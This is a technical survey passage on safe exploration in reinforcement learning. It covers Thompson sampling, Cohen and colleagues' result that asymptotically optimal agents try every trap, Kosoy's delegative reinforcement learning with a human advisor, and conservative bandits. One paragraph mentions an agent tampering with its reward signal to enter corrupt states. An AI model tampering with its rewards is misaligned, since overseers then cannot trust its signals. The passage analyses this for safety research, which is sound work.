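Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, drop the Markov assumption. An environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the whole history, and the agent has a prior over a countable class that includes the true one. It samples an environment and follows the optimal policy for it over one effective horizon, a stretch long enough to contain nearly all the discounted weight of the future. Then it samples again. For every true environment $\mu$ in the class,

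$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^{\mathrm{TS}}_\mu(h_t)\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $V^*_\mu$ is the best attainable discounted future reward and $V^{\mathrm{TS}}_\mu$ is what Thompson sampling obtains, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The proof shows that the posterior comes to concentrate on environments that correctly predict the results of the agent's own behaviour. That behaviour includes, with some probability, the optimal policy for each environment that keeps posterior weight. Write $\pi_\mu$ for the optimal policy in the true environment and $\pi_\rho$ for the optimal policy in a sampled environment $\rho$. Late enough, and with high probability,

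$$V_\mu^{\pi_\mu} \approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu} \le V_\rho^{\pi_\rho} \approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho},$$

so the sampled policy is nearly optimal in the true environment.

Both values in the theorem start from the history the agent has already produced, so the theorem does not protect against traps. In Kosoy's example, Thompson sampling is optimal in this sense from the second round on, because by then it either knows the safe action or is in a trap where all actions are equally good. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that an agent that is optimal in this sense must even try every trap, since any of them could hold a large reward.

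For regret measured from the start, they add a recoverability assumption. An agent that behaves as badly as possible until time $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy must, as $t$ grows, expect almost the same future value as one that behaved optimally throughout:

$$\sup_\pi \Big| \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] \Big| \to 0.$$

If the discount function is also well behaved, with an effective horizon that grows more slowly than $t$, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment. The theorem gives no rate. Even a process in which the agent can always return to where it was may not be recoverable. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, for example, a detour of ten rounds without reward loses nearly 10 per cent of the remaining value, however late it happens. Weakly communicating processes with finitely many states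 are recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality can be dangerous. Their strongest result concerns agents whose value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to secure near-maximal reward for ever, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause it with probability at least some $\epsilon > 0$.

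The proof uses a lemma that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it stopped trying some action after $n$ attempts. Its experience would then fit equally well with a computable environment that is identical except that attempt $n+1$ leads to maximal reward for ever. The agent would stay far from optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. Each attempt at a dangerous action causes the disaster with probability at least $\epsilon$, so the probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts.

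It is less clear how far the theorem covers Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues have a second version for weakly optimal agents, whose shortfall need only vanish on average over time, and they count Thompson sampling as one. But Leike and colleagues proved convergence in expectation and left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. The theorem's mechanism does seem to apply. As long as the agent avoids an action, no observation counts against the hypothesis that trying it once more leads to heaven, so the agent will keep sampling that hypothesis from time to time.

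The theorem's other outcome, in which destruction becomes inaccessible, is also open to interpretation. Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world could only lose the ability to destroy itself by losing much of its ability to act. They concede that the word would not fit a chess program.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its posterior need not behave this way. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent tries action 1 in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 will ever improve is about 1 in 103. Trying it again would forfeit 10 per cent of the value of staying with action 0, so the agent never does. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, because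 it may miss a permanent improvement, but it also stops taking risks for a remote chance of gain.

### Three fallbacks for the same trap

No algorithm can solve Kosoy's example as it stands, so suppose the agent has a third option in $s_1$ that never leads into the trap. The three versions below differ in the option's reward and in what the agent learns by taking it. The figures are direct calculations for this example at even prior odds and do not come from a published theorem.

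- A null action pays 0, leaves the agent in $s_1$ and reveals nothing.
- A baseline pays a known reward $c$ between 0 and 1 and also reveals nothing about $a$ and $b$.
- An advisor acts for one round in the agent's place, always takes the safe action and lets the agent see which one it was. The agent pays a fee $f$ for each request.

| Fallback | Information from one use | Regret if the agent never risks the trap | Lowest possible Bayesian regret |
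|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | it cannot avoid the risk | $T/2$ |
| Null action | 0 | $T$ | $T/2$ |
| Baseline paying $c$ | 0 | $(1-c)\,T$ | $\min\{\tfrac12,\, 1-c\}\; T$ |
| Advisor with fee $f < T/2$ | $\ln 2$ nats | $f$ | $f$ |

The null action keeps the agent out of the trap but does not lower the regret. An agent that waits for $n$ rounds and then guesses loses $n + (T-n)/2$ on average, which grows with $n$. A baseline with $c = 0.9$ reduces the regret over 1,000 rounds from 500 to 100. That may be good enough in practice, but the regret is still linear in $T$ because the agent never learns. With the advisor, one request removes all the uncertainty, and the information ratio of that round is $f^2/\ln 2$, which does not depend on $T$.

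Liaw and Plaut prove a general result of the first kind. In their model abstaining is a null action, and they consider inputs that all lie at distance $T$ from 0. Committing might pay 1 everywhere, or it might pay $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, which is $1 - LT$ for these inputs. Until the agent commits, it has no evidence about which is the case. If both are equally likely, an agent that never commits has an average regret of $T/2$, and one that commits at least once has an average regret of at least $(LT-1)/2$. Any mixture of the two is at least as bad as the better one, so regret is linear. (The last line of their proof includes a factor that is zero for an agent that never commits, but the mixture argument does not need it.)

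Abstaining is useful in their model when some inputs are familiar enough for the agent to commit without much risk. Rewards change at a limited rate with the distance between inputs, so committing near a familiar input can do only limited harm, and the result is informative. When inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, their algorithm has sublinear regret, although the bound depends exponentially on the dimension of the inputs. They report that other work with safe fallbacks generally assumes that the harm in any one round is bounded and that the fallback exceeds the required performance by a known margin. In all these cases, the agent learns from actions other than the fallback, and the fallback only limits how often it must take them.

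It is enough for a fallback to reveal information gradually. Suppose the null action in the example also gives a reading that correctly identifies the safe action with probability 0.7. An agent that keeps testing until one action leads by seven readings needs about 17 tests and then enters the trap with probability 0.003. Its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 20. Over a million rounds, the best lead is 15 readings and the expected regret is about 41. With this fallback, regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, even though each test earns no reward.

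Thompson sampling would use none of these fallbacks, because under either hypothesis one of the two original actions gives more reward. The agent would still choose between those two by coin toss and lose $T/2$ on average. Information-directed sampling would choose the advisor, since asking loses less reward than guessing and yields the same information. An agent based on posterior sampling needs a separate rule for when to ask, like the one in Kosoy's algorithm.

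The advisor must also be reliable. If it takes the wrong action in 1 per cent of cases, a single request adds $T/100$ to the expected regret, which is then linear again. When several actions are safe, the advisor must sometimes take the best one, because it never reveals that action if it always picks a mediocre one. Kosoy therefore requires an advisor that never enters a trap and that takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability in every state.

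Kosoy's regret bound covers finitely many hypotheses and states. In 2024, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* posed as an open problem whether an agent can keep both its regret and its requests for help sublinear in $T$ when actions can be irreversible and it gets only one attempt. Plaut and colleagues have since proved that it can, even with infinitely many states, if knowledge carries over between similar states and regret is measured against the advisor's performance.

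## Posterior sampling that delegates to an advisor

Thompson sampling by itself would never delegate to an advisor, so Kosoy adds a rule for when to delegate. In a setting she calls delegative reinforcement learning, the combined algorithm has sublinear regret even if the environment contains traps and never resets.

Kosoy has in mind tasks such as controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, where a fatal mistake during training is unacceptable and no simulation is accurate enough to train in. Avoiding traps takes prior knowledge. People have that knowledge for any task they can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. An agent that can hand over control to a person can learn from what that person does. To Kosoy's knowledge, nobody had proved a regret bound for such a setting before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported the work, and MIRI's *New paper*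 (2019) announced it for a workshop on safe machine learning.

### The model

The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Hypothesis $k$ consists of a transition rule for the environment and an advisor policy $v_k(a \mid s)$, the probability that the advisor takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent knows the reward function, which depends only on the state and takes values between 0 and 1.

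In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor, whose action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. When the agent delegates, it sees both the advisor's action and the next state. Delegating carries no penalty. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that the agent and the advisor must share one set of actions and take turns. This condition holds when two people share a keyboard, but not when a person and a robot cook together, each with their own arms.

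Kosoy calls an advisor $\epsilon$-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- It takes some optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. Optimal here means optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

Under each hypothesis, the advisor must be $\epsilon$-sane for the environment that the hypothesis describes.

Delegating in every round would keep the agent out of traps, but its regret could still be linear. In a bandit, for example, every arm is safe, so an advisor that pulls arms at random is $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below one over the number of arms. To achieve sublinear regret, the agent has to become better than its advisor.

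### The algorithm

The algorithm is a form of PSRL without resets. It has two parameters: an interval length $\tau$ and a threshold $\eta$ for discarding hypotheses.

1. At the start of each interval of $\tau$ rounds, draw a hypothesis $j$ from the current beliefs. Let $\pi_j$ be an optimal policy under $j$ that uses only actions the advisor takes with probability greater than $\epsilon$ under $j$.
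2. In each round, check the action $a = \pi_j(s)$. If $v_k(a \mid s) > 0$ for every remaining hypothesis $k$, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the next state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is now below $\eta$, and rescale the others to add up to 1.

If step 4 discards $j$ itself, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates if no action passes.

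As long as the true hypothesis has not been discarded, any action that passes the check has positive probability under the true advisor policy. A sane advisor takes only safe actions, so the action is safe.

In a reply included in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy explains that the agent needs only to be fairly confident that the advisor could take an action in a given state before taking it there itself. This corrects the essay's initial description, in which the agent restricts itself to actions it has seen the advisor take. Each hypothesis covers the advisor's behaviour in all states, so evidence from one state can make the agent confident in another. The regret bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses and not on the number of states.

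Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force the agent to delegate.

For example, suppose action $b$ always gives a reward of 0.5, while action $a$ gives a reward of 1 under hypothesis 1 and leads into a trap under hypothesis 2. The advisor usually takes $b$, but under hypothesis 1 it takes $a$ 10% of the time. Each hypothesis has prior probability 0.5, and $\eta = 0.05$.

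When the agent draws hypothesis 2, it takes $b$, which passes the check, and learns nothing. When it draws hypothesis 1, it delegates. If the advisor takes $a$, hypothesis 2 is impossible and the agent takes $a$ from then on. If the advisor takes $b$, the odds on hypothesis 1 fall by a tenth. After 28 such delegations in a row, the agent discards hypothesis 1 and takes $b$ forever.

If hypothesis 2 is true, the agent delegates 28 times and never enters the trap. If hypothesis 1 is true, it delegates 9.5 times on average, but with probability 0.05 it discards that hypothesis and loses 0.5 in every round afterward. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.001 reduces that probability to about 0.001 and raises the maximum number of delegations to 66.

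### A limit on the number of delegations

The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about the advisor. Under the sampled hypothesis $j$, the advisor takes action $a$ with probability greater than $\epsilon$. Under at least one other remaining hypothesis, it never takes $a$. Both have probability at least $\eta$, so the advisor's choice is informative, and Kosoy proves that a delegation yields at least

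$$\eta \ln\!\big(1 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon - 1}\big) \text{ nats}$$

of information about which hypothesis is true.

In the proof, let $p$ be the probability that the advisor will take $a$, averaged over the agent's beliefs, and fix some number $u$ below $\epsilon$.

- If $p > u$, learning that the dissenting hypothesis is true would lower the probability from $p$ to 0. The divergence is at least $\ln \frac{1}{1-u}$.
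- If $p \le u$, learning that $j$ is true would raise the probability from $p$ to more than $\epsilon$. The divergence is at least $\epsilon \ln \frac{\epsilon}{u} + (1-\epsilon) \ln \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-u}$.

Mutual information is an expected divergence, and in either case a hypothesis with probability at least $\eta$ contributes the stated amount. The best choice of $u$ makes the two limits equal. This requires $\frac{u}{1-u} = \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}$, and substituting it into the first limit gives Kosoy's formula. (If the agent has already discarded $j$ and no action passes the check, the same reasoning applies to the advisor's most likely action. The proof then also needs $\epsilon$ to be smaller than one over the number of actions.)

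The total information cannot exceed the initial entropy $\ln N$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of delegations}] \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta \ln\!\big(1 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\big)}.$$

For small $\epsilon$, the logarithm in the denominator is about $\epsilon/e$, so the limit is about $e \ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. An advisor that rarely demonstrates the best action therefore has to act more often.

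The proof uses the same entropy argument, but bounds the number of delegations instead of regret. The bound has no square root because every delegation yields at least a fixed amount of information.

### The risk of discarding the truth

A lower $\eta$ raises the limit on delegations, while a higher one makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. The agent discards a hypothesis only when the probability that the hypothesis is true is below $\eta$. It can discard at most $N-1$ hypotheses, so the probability that it discards the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$. The table shows both limits for $N = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

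| $\eta$ | Limit on the probability of discarding the truth | Limit on expected delegations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 1,212 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 6,058 |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 60,578 |

Making the agent ten times less likely to discard the truth multiplies the limit on delegations by ten. The actual increase can be far smaller. In the example with the cautious advisor, lowering $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raised the maximum number of delegations from 28 to 66, while the general limit for two hypotheses rose from 365 to about 18,200.

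Kosoy's limit of $\eta(N-1)$ holds on average over the hypotheses, but a slightly larger limit holds whichever hypothesis is true. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability starts at $N$ and, as in Liu and Li's proof, does not rise on average. The chance that this posterior probability ever falls below $\eta$ is therefore at most $\eta N$.

Discarding hypotheses also complicates the proof, because the entropy argument requires exact posteriors, and the agent's posterior is no longer exact once it has set some probabilities to zero. Kosoy solves this by analysing an imaginary environment with an extra signal. If the agent is about to discard the true hypothesis, the signal reveals it. If no signal comes, the hypotheses below the threshold must be false, so setting their probabilities to zero is a correct Bayesian update. The agent behaves the same way in the real and imaginary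 environments unless it discards the truth. Kosoy bounds the expected number of delegations in the imaginary environment and the probability of exceeding a given number of delegations in the real one.

### Regret within an interval

The agent also loses reward when it follows the policy of a false hypothesis. Let $\zeta_j$ be the probability of hypothesis $j$ at the start of an interval, and $U$ the average reward in the interval. Let $\Delta_j$ be the increase in the expected value of $U$, when the agent follows the policy for $j$, from learning that $j$ is true. Compared with an agent that samples the true hypothesis, the expected loss is

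$$\rho = \sum_j \zeta_j \Delta_j.$$

If $\rho$ is large, the rewards depend on which hypothesis is true, so observing them is informative. By Pinsker's inequality, the information gained in the interval is at least

$$g \ge 2\sum_j \zeta_j^2 \Delta_j^2.$$

Kosoy then notes that every remaining hypothesis has probability at least $\eta$, so $\sum_j \zeta_j^2\Delta_j^2 \ge \eta \sum_j \zeta_j \Delta_j^2 \ge \eta \rho^2$, and the information ratio $\rho^2/g$ is at most $1/(2\eta)$.

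The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a tighter bound, which is not in Kosoy's paper. It implies $\rho^2 \le N\sum_j \zeta_j^2\Delta_j^2 \le \tfrac{N}{2} g$, so the ratio is at most $N/2$. This is Russo and Van Roy's bound for unrelated actions, with hypotheses in place of actions. For ten hypotheses the bound is 5, whereas $1/(2\eta)$ is 10 when $\eta = 0.05$ and 500 when $\eta = 0.001$.

Two losses remain. One arises because even the agent used for comparison so far, which samples the true hypothesis, sometimes delegates, and the advisor may choose a poor action. Kosoy counts the whole interval's reward as lost whenever this happens. The agent samples the true hypothesis with probability at least $\eta$ in each interval, so the expected number of delegations with the true hypothesis sampled throughout is at most $1/\eta$ times the expected number in the real process. The resulting loss is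 of order $\tau \ln N/(\eta^2\epsilon)$, with one factor of $1/\eta$ from the limit on delegations and the other from this comparison.

The other loss arises because the agent may end an interval in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached. Kosoy measures this effect by the largest rate at which the value of a state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, changes with $\gamma$. For example, if a state is ten rounds away from a permanent reward of 1, its value is $\gamma^{10}$, which changes at a rate of at most 10. The average of this largest rate over the hypotheses is $\bar B$. A non-fatal mistake loses about $\bar B$ rounds' worth of reward, and there are about $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\tau}$ intervals within the effective horizon, so the total loss is of order $\bar B/((1-\gamma)\tau)$.

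This last step depends on the agent avoiding traps. Safe actions preserve long-run value on average, so bad luck or poor choices during an interval can only delay future rewards.

### The regret bound and its exponent

Let $M = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, and let $A$ be the number of actions. Kosoy's Theorem 1 combines the four losses. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the average regret over the $N$ hypotheses, as a fraction of the largest possible total reward $M$, is at most

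$$C\left(\eta N + \frac{\bar B}{\tau} + \sqrt{\frac{\tau \ln N}{\eta M}} + \frac{\tau \ln N}{\eta^2 M}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + A\Big)\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. In order, the terms cover discarding the truth, recoverable errors, sampling false hypotheses and delegating.

Her corollary sets $\eta$ proportional to $M^{-1/4}$ and $\tau$ proportional to $M^{1/4}$, so all four terms are of order $M^{-1/4}$. Multiplying by $M$ gives a total regret of order $M^{3/4}$, or $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order $M^{1/4}$, or $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes a hundred times longer, the regret bound grows by a factor of about 32 and the bound on delegations by a factor of about three. Adding a fixed penalty for each delegation would therefore not change the order of the regret.

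No other choice of $\eta$ and $\tau$ would give this bound a better exponent. Suppose regret is to be of order $M^e$. The first term then requires $\eta$ to be at most of order $M^{e-1}$, and the second requires $\tau$ to be at least of order $M^{1-e}$. With these values, total regret from delegating is of order

$$\frac{\tau}{\eta^2} = M^{3(1-e)},$$

which is at most $M^e$ only if $e \ge 3/4$. Regret from sampling false hypotheses is of order $\sqrt{M\tau/\eta} = M^{(3-2e)/2}$, which leads to the same condition.

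The better ratio of $N/2$ changes the sampling regret to order $\sqrt{M\tau}$, and $e = 2/3$ would be enough for that term. But the delegation term still requires $e = 3/4$, so the exponent does not improve. Reaching $2/3$ would also require removing one of the two factors of $1/\eta$ from the delegation term.

With realistic numbers, the horizon has to be very long before the bound is informative. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar B = 9$. For a horizon of 276 million rounds, Kosoy's formulas give $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 100$. With $C = 1$, the four terms are:

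| Source of regret | Share of the largest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Discarding the truth | 0.10 |
| Recoverable errors | 0.09 |
| Sampling false hypotheses | 0.009 |
| Delegating | 0.10 |

The total is about 0.30. Sampling false hypotheses, the only source of regret in the original entropy argument, contributes the least.

This bound is an average over the hypotheses. For a bound that holds under any single hypothesis, Kosoy multiplies it by $N$, which gives 3.0 here, worse than the trivial limit of 1. The multiplied bound drops below 1 only for horizons longer than about 22 billion rounds. The limit on delegations is more useful. Over 276 million rounds, the expected number of delegations is at most about 6,060, or one round in 46,000.

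The algorithm also requires the discount factor in advance, because $\eta$ and $\tau$ depend on it. The guarantee does not extend to a horizon longer than planned.

### Earlier versions

Kosoy developed the idea in a series of forum posts. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function, while the advisor knows both. The environment does not have to be a Markov decision process. Regret there is of order $M^{2/3}$, a better rate than in the later paper, but the advisor must be more likely to take the optimal action than any other action.

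*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) relaxes this condition. The agent now observes the reward, and the advisor only has to avoid traps and take a nearly optimal action with some minimum probability. The environment must be a finite decision process, and the regret is of order $M^{3/4}$. Unlike the 2019 bound, this one does not specify how the regret depends on $N$, $\epsilon$ and the environment. The 2017 paper also proves that an agent can learn when there are countably many hypotheses, but it gives no rate.

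The 2017 post also allows corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. An agent might enter such a state by tampering with its reward signal. The regret bound still holds if the advisor never leads the agent from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one and some nearly optimal course of action also avoids corrupt states.

In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen suggested that the result applies only if the agent can always get back to every state. He was responding to a step in the proof that removes states the agent cannot reach from its starting point. Removing these states does not affect the agent's regret. The theorem still covers traps like the one in Kosoy's example, which the agent can reach from the start but cannot return from.

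### Advisors that cannot prevent a catastrophe

In the 2017 post, Kosoy called her conditions unrealistic for human advisors, because they assume that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. This is a serious restriction if the agent's purpose is to prevent one. If a catastrophe becomes slightly more likely with every round of delay, any advisor that does not act at once loses long-run value and so fails the first condition.

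In later work on the same forum, Kosoy replaced this condition with a weaker one. In each round spent in a dangerous state, the advisor may lose long-run value with a small probability $\delta$, but it must still avoid traps once the danger is over. Suppose the best policy takes $m$ rounds on average to reach safety. In the main case of interest, where $\delta$ is much larger than $1/M$ and $m$ is much smaller than $M$, the agent's regret as a fraction of the maximum is of order $\delta\, m^{1/4} M^{3/4}$.

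Her example amounts to entering a code of $n$ binary digits to prevent a disaster that strikes with probability $n^{-5}$ per round. The advisor enters and deletes digits at random. It rarely confirms a wrong code, but when it sees the correct code, it confirms it with probability $\epsilon$. For $n = 30$, the disaster has a one in 24 million chance of striking each round, and the advisor would need about a billion rounds to find the code, so it will almost certainly fail to prevent the disaster. An agent with a fixed list of candidate codes can enter each one and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it.

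As $n$ grows, the agent's probability of failing goes to 0, whereas the advisor's goes to 1 if it acts alone. The agent can therefore prevent a catastrophe that its advisor could not. But this advantage depends on the correct code already being on the agent's list. The bound on the agent's probability of failing is also weak, of order $n^{-1/4}$. If the constant were 1, the bound would be 0.43 for 30 digits and would fall to 0.1 only at 10,000 digits.

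### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these bounds assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If none is, the check in step 2 can fail without warning, because it cannot detect an error that all the hypotheses share. Suppose an action leads into a trap and the real advisor would never take it, but under every hypothesis the advisor might. The agent sees no disagreement among the hypotheses, so it takes the action without asking the advisor.

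Adding hypotheses sharply raises the limit on expected delegations. To keep the probability of discarding the truth below 1 per cent, the threshold $\eta$ must be about $0.01/N$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is then about 54,500 for ten hypotheses and 18 million for a thousand. Each hypothesis combines an environment with an advisor, so ten possible environments and ten possible advisors make a hundred hypotheses.

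*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* argues that no list of complete descriptions can contain the truth about the real world. A complete description of the world would have to include the computer the agent runs on, and therefore the agent's own list of descriptions. The essay presents infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel, as one response to this problem. In this theory, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions and can leave some questions open. For example, the hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 contains every distribution with this property and makes no prediction about the even-numbered bits.

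Such hypotheses are easier to get right because they specify less. The 2019 proof relies on Bayes' rule and on the entropy of a single distribution over $N$ complete hypotheses, so it does not apply to these hypotheses without modification.

### When the advisor makes mistakes

An advisor that is nearly always safe does not satisfy the conditions. Suppose it makes a fatal choice in one delegation out of a thousand. Over the 1,212 delegations that the limit allows for $\eta = 0.05$, it would lead the agent into a trap with probability 0.70. If $\eta$ falls as the horizon grows, the limit on delegations rises, and so does this risk.

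The advisor's mistakes also undermine the agent's own check, which passes an action if the advisor takes it with positive probability under every remaining hypothesis. A realistic model of a person would give every possible mistake at least a tiny probability. If all the hypotheses did so, every action would pass, the agent would never delegate, and the algorithm would reduce to ordinary PSRL with a rule for discarding hypotheses. Requiring the probability to be above some minimum might help, but Kosoy's proof does not cover that change.

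The advisor must also be safe in every state, including those it would never enter by itself, because an agent following a sampled policy may reach such states and delegate there. For example, a surgeon who is reliable in routine operations might be much less reliable after a robot has begun an unusual procedure.

The second condition, that the advisor sometimes takes an optimal action, allows the agent to outperform the advisor. Plaut and colleagues don't need this condition because they compare the agent with the advisor when each acts separately from the same starting state. Their guarantee allows the advisor to be far from optimal, but it doesn't ensure that the agent does better than the advisor.

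## Baseline policies, mentors and harm thresholds as fallbacks

Kosoy's agent falls back on an advisor when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do. Other researchers keep a safe fallback but change what it is and how the agent decides when to use it. In conservative bandits, the fallback is a default action with a known reward. Another design gives the agent a mentor it can ask about unfamiliar situations. A harm threshold requires no helper, because the agent refuses any action that would be too dangerous under some plausible hypothesis.

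### Conservative bandits

A company with a policy that works may want to look for a better one without losing much revenue in the meantime. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Wu, Shariff and colleagues let the agent explore only while it keeps a set fraction of the reward that the default action would have earned. If the default earns a known reward $r$ per round and $\mu(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$, the constraint is

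$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(A_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, r \quad \text{in every round } t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction that the company is willing to lose. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards that the agent actually receives, so bad luck can also break it.

The agent's budget is the left side minus the right. With $r = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget, and a round with zero reward removes 0.45. The agent must therefore play the default nine times before it can try one completely unknown action.

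The algorithm of Wu and colleagues first picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of its reward. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the budget that would remain after playing that arm. The agent plays the arm if this bound is positive and the default otherwise. The agent learns nothing from the default, whose reward is already known, but default rounds build up the budget for later experiments.

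### How many rounds the fallback takes

The regret has two parts. In learning rounds, the agent follows its usual algorithm and incurs that algorithm's regret. Each default round adds the gap $\Delta$ between the best action and the default. The remaining step is to bound the number of default rounds, $b$.

Suppose the agent has had $n$ learning rounds. Its algorithm has low regret, so a cautious estimate of the reward from these rounds is at least $n(r + \Delta) - c\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ depends on the problem and grows slowly with the horizon. Leaving aside the action under consideration, the agent plays the default only if

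$$n(r+\Delta) - c\sqrt{n} + b\,r < (1-\alpha)(n+b)\,r.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\alpha r\, b < c\sqrt{n} - (\Delta + \alpha r)\,n \le \frac{c^2}{4(\Delta + \alpha r)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b < \frac{c^2}{4\alpha r(\Delta + \alpha r)}.$$

The reward lost to learning grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the advantage over the required reward grows like $n$, so after enough learning rounds the agent no longer needs the default. With $c = 10$, $r = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 2,000 default rounds, over which the agent loses 400 units of reward. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit rises to about 24,400 rounds.

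*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) uses the same split for another optimistic algorithm. It also covers a looser constraint that applies only at the end of each fixed-length phase. Under this constraint, if the default reward is constant, the agent can explore freely for a fraction $\alpha$ of the first phase, because playing the default for the rest of the phase would earn enough to meet the constraint even if exploration earned nothing.

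These guarantees rely on confidence sets. An entropy bound could limit the average regret in the learning rounds, but the agent's check needs a lower bound on reward that holds in the particular run.

The constraint also assumes that a bad round loses a bounded amount of reward, because no budget can cover a loss that lasts for the rest of the horizon. Suppose the agent in the example plays the default for 900 rounds and then tries an action that leads into a trap with zero reward. Its total reward stays at 450, and the constraint fails from round 1,001 onwards.

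### Thompson sampling with a baseline

*Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extended this approach to Thompson sampling. Its algorithm, LinCCB-TS, is for contextual bandits in which the expected reward is linear in an action's $d$ features. The default is now a baseline policy that may depend on the context and whose expected rewards the agent knows. Each round has three steps.

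1. Draw a parameter vector from a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimate, and find the best action under it.
2. Add the sampled estimates for all earlier learning rounds, the estimate for the proposed action and the rewards of the baseline rounds, and subtract a margin for error.
3. If the result is at least $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline would have earned, take the proposed action. Otherwise, take the baseline action.

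The algorithm updates its estimate only after learning rounds. With $K$ actions, a baseline reward of at least $r$ and a baseline gap between $\Delta_l$ and $\Delta_h$, the proof gives regret of order

$$d\sqrt{T}\,\min\{\sqrt{d}, \sqrt{\ln K}\} \;+\; \frac{\Delta_h\, d^2 \min\{d, \ln K\}}{\alpha r(\Delta_l + \alpha r)},$$

up to logarithms, with high probability. (The printed theorem divides by the last denominator twice, which the proof does not support.) The second term is the cost of the baseline rounds and has the same form as the limit above. Compared with an earlier optimistic algorithm, the first term is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ and the second by a factor of $d$. Deb and colleagues trace the first factor to the standard analysis of Thompson sampling without constraints.

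The limit on baseline rounds is informative only over long horizons. With ten features, ten actions, and $r$, $\alpha$ and the gap as in the example, the limit exceeds the total number of rounds until that total reaches about 4.3 million, even if we ignore the limit's constant.

The safety check also appears to have a gap, because the margin as printed covers the estimates from earlier learning rounds but not the estimate for the proposed action. In the first round, the check therefore compares the baseline with a random draw with a large spread and will often pass an action that earns nothing. The proof that the algorithm satisfies the constraint needs a margin for the proposed action too. Adding one should not change the order of the regret bound.

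Deb and colleagues motivate the algorithm by noting that ordinary Thompson sampling has performed well in practice, but they report no experiments, so it is unclear whether their algorithm would too.

Moradipari, Amani and colleagues proposed safe linear Thompson sampling in 2019 for a stricter problem, where a limit applies in every round. Good results in earlier rounds therefore can't make up for a risky action.

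### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. In each round the agent sees an input $x$ and chooses an action $y$. The payoff $\mu(x, y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's on the same inputs.

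Total regret has to tend to zero here, so sublinear regret is not enough. An agent that takes a risk of 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds survives with probability 0.37, so the risk per round has to fall faster than $1/T$.

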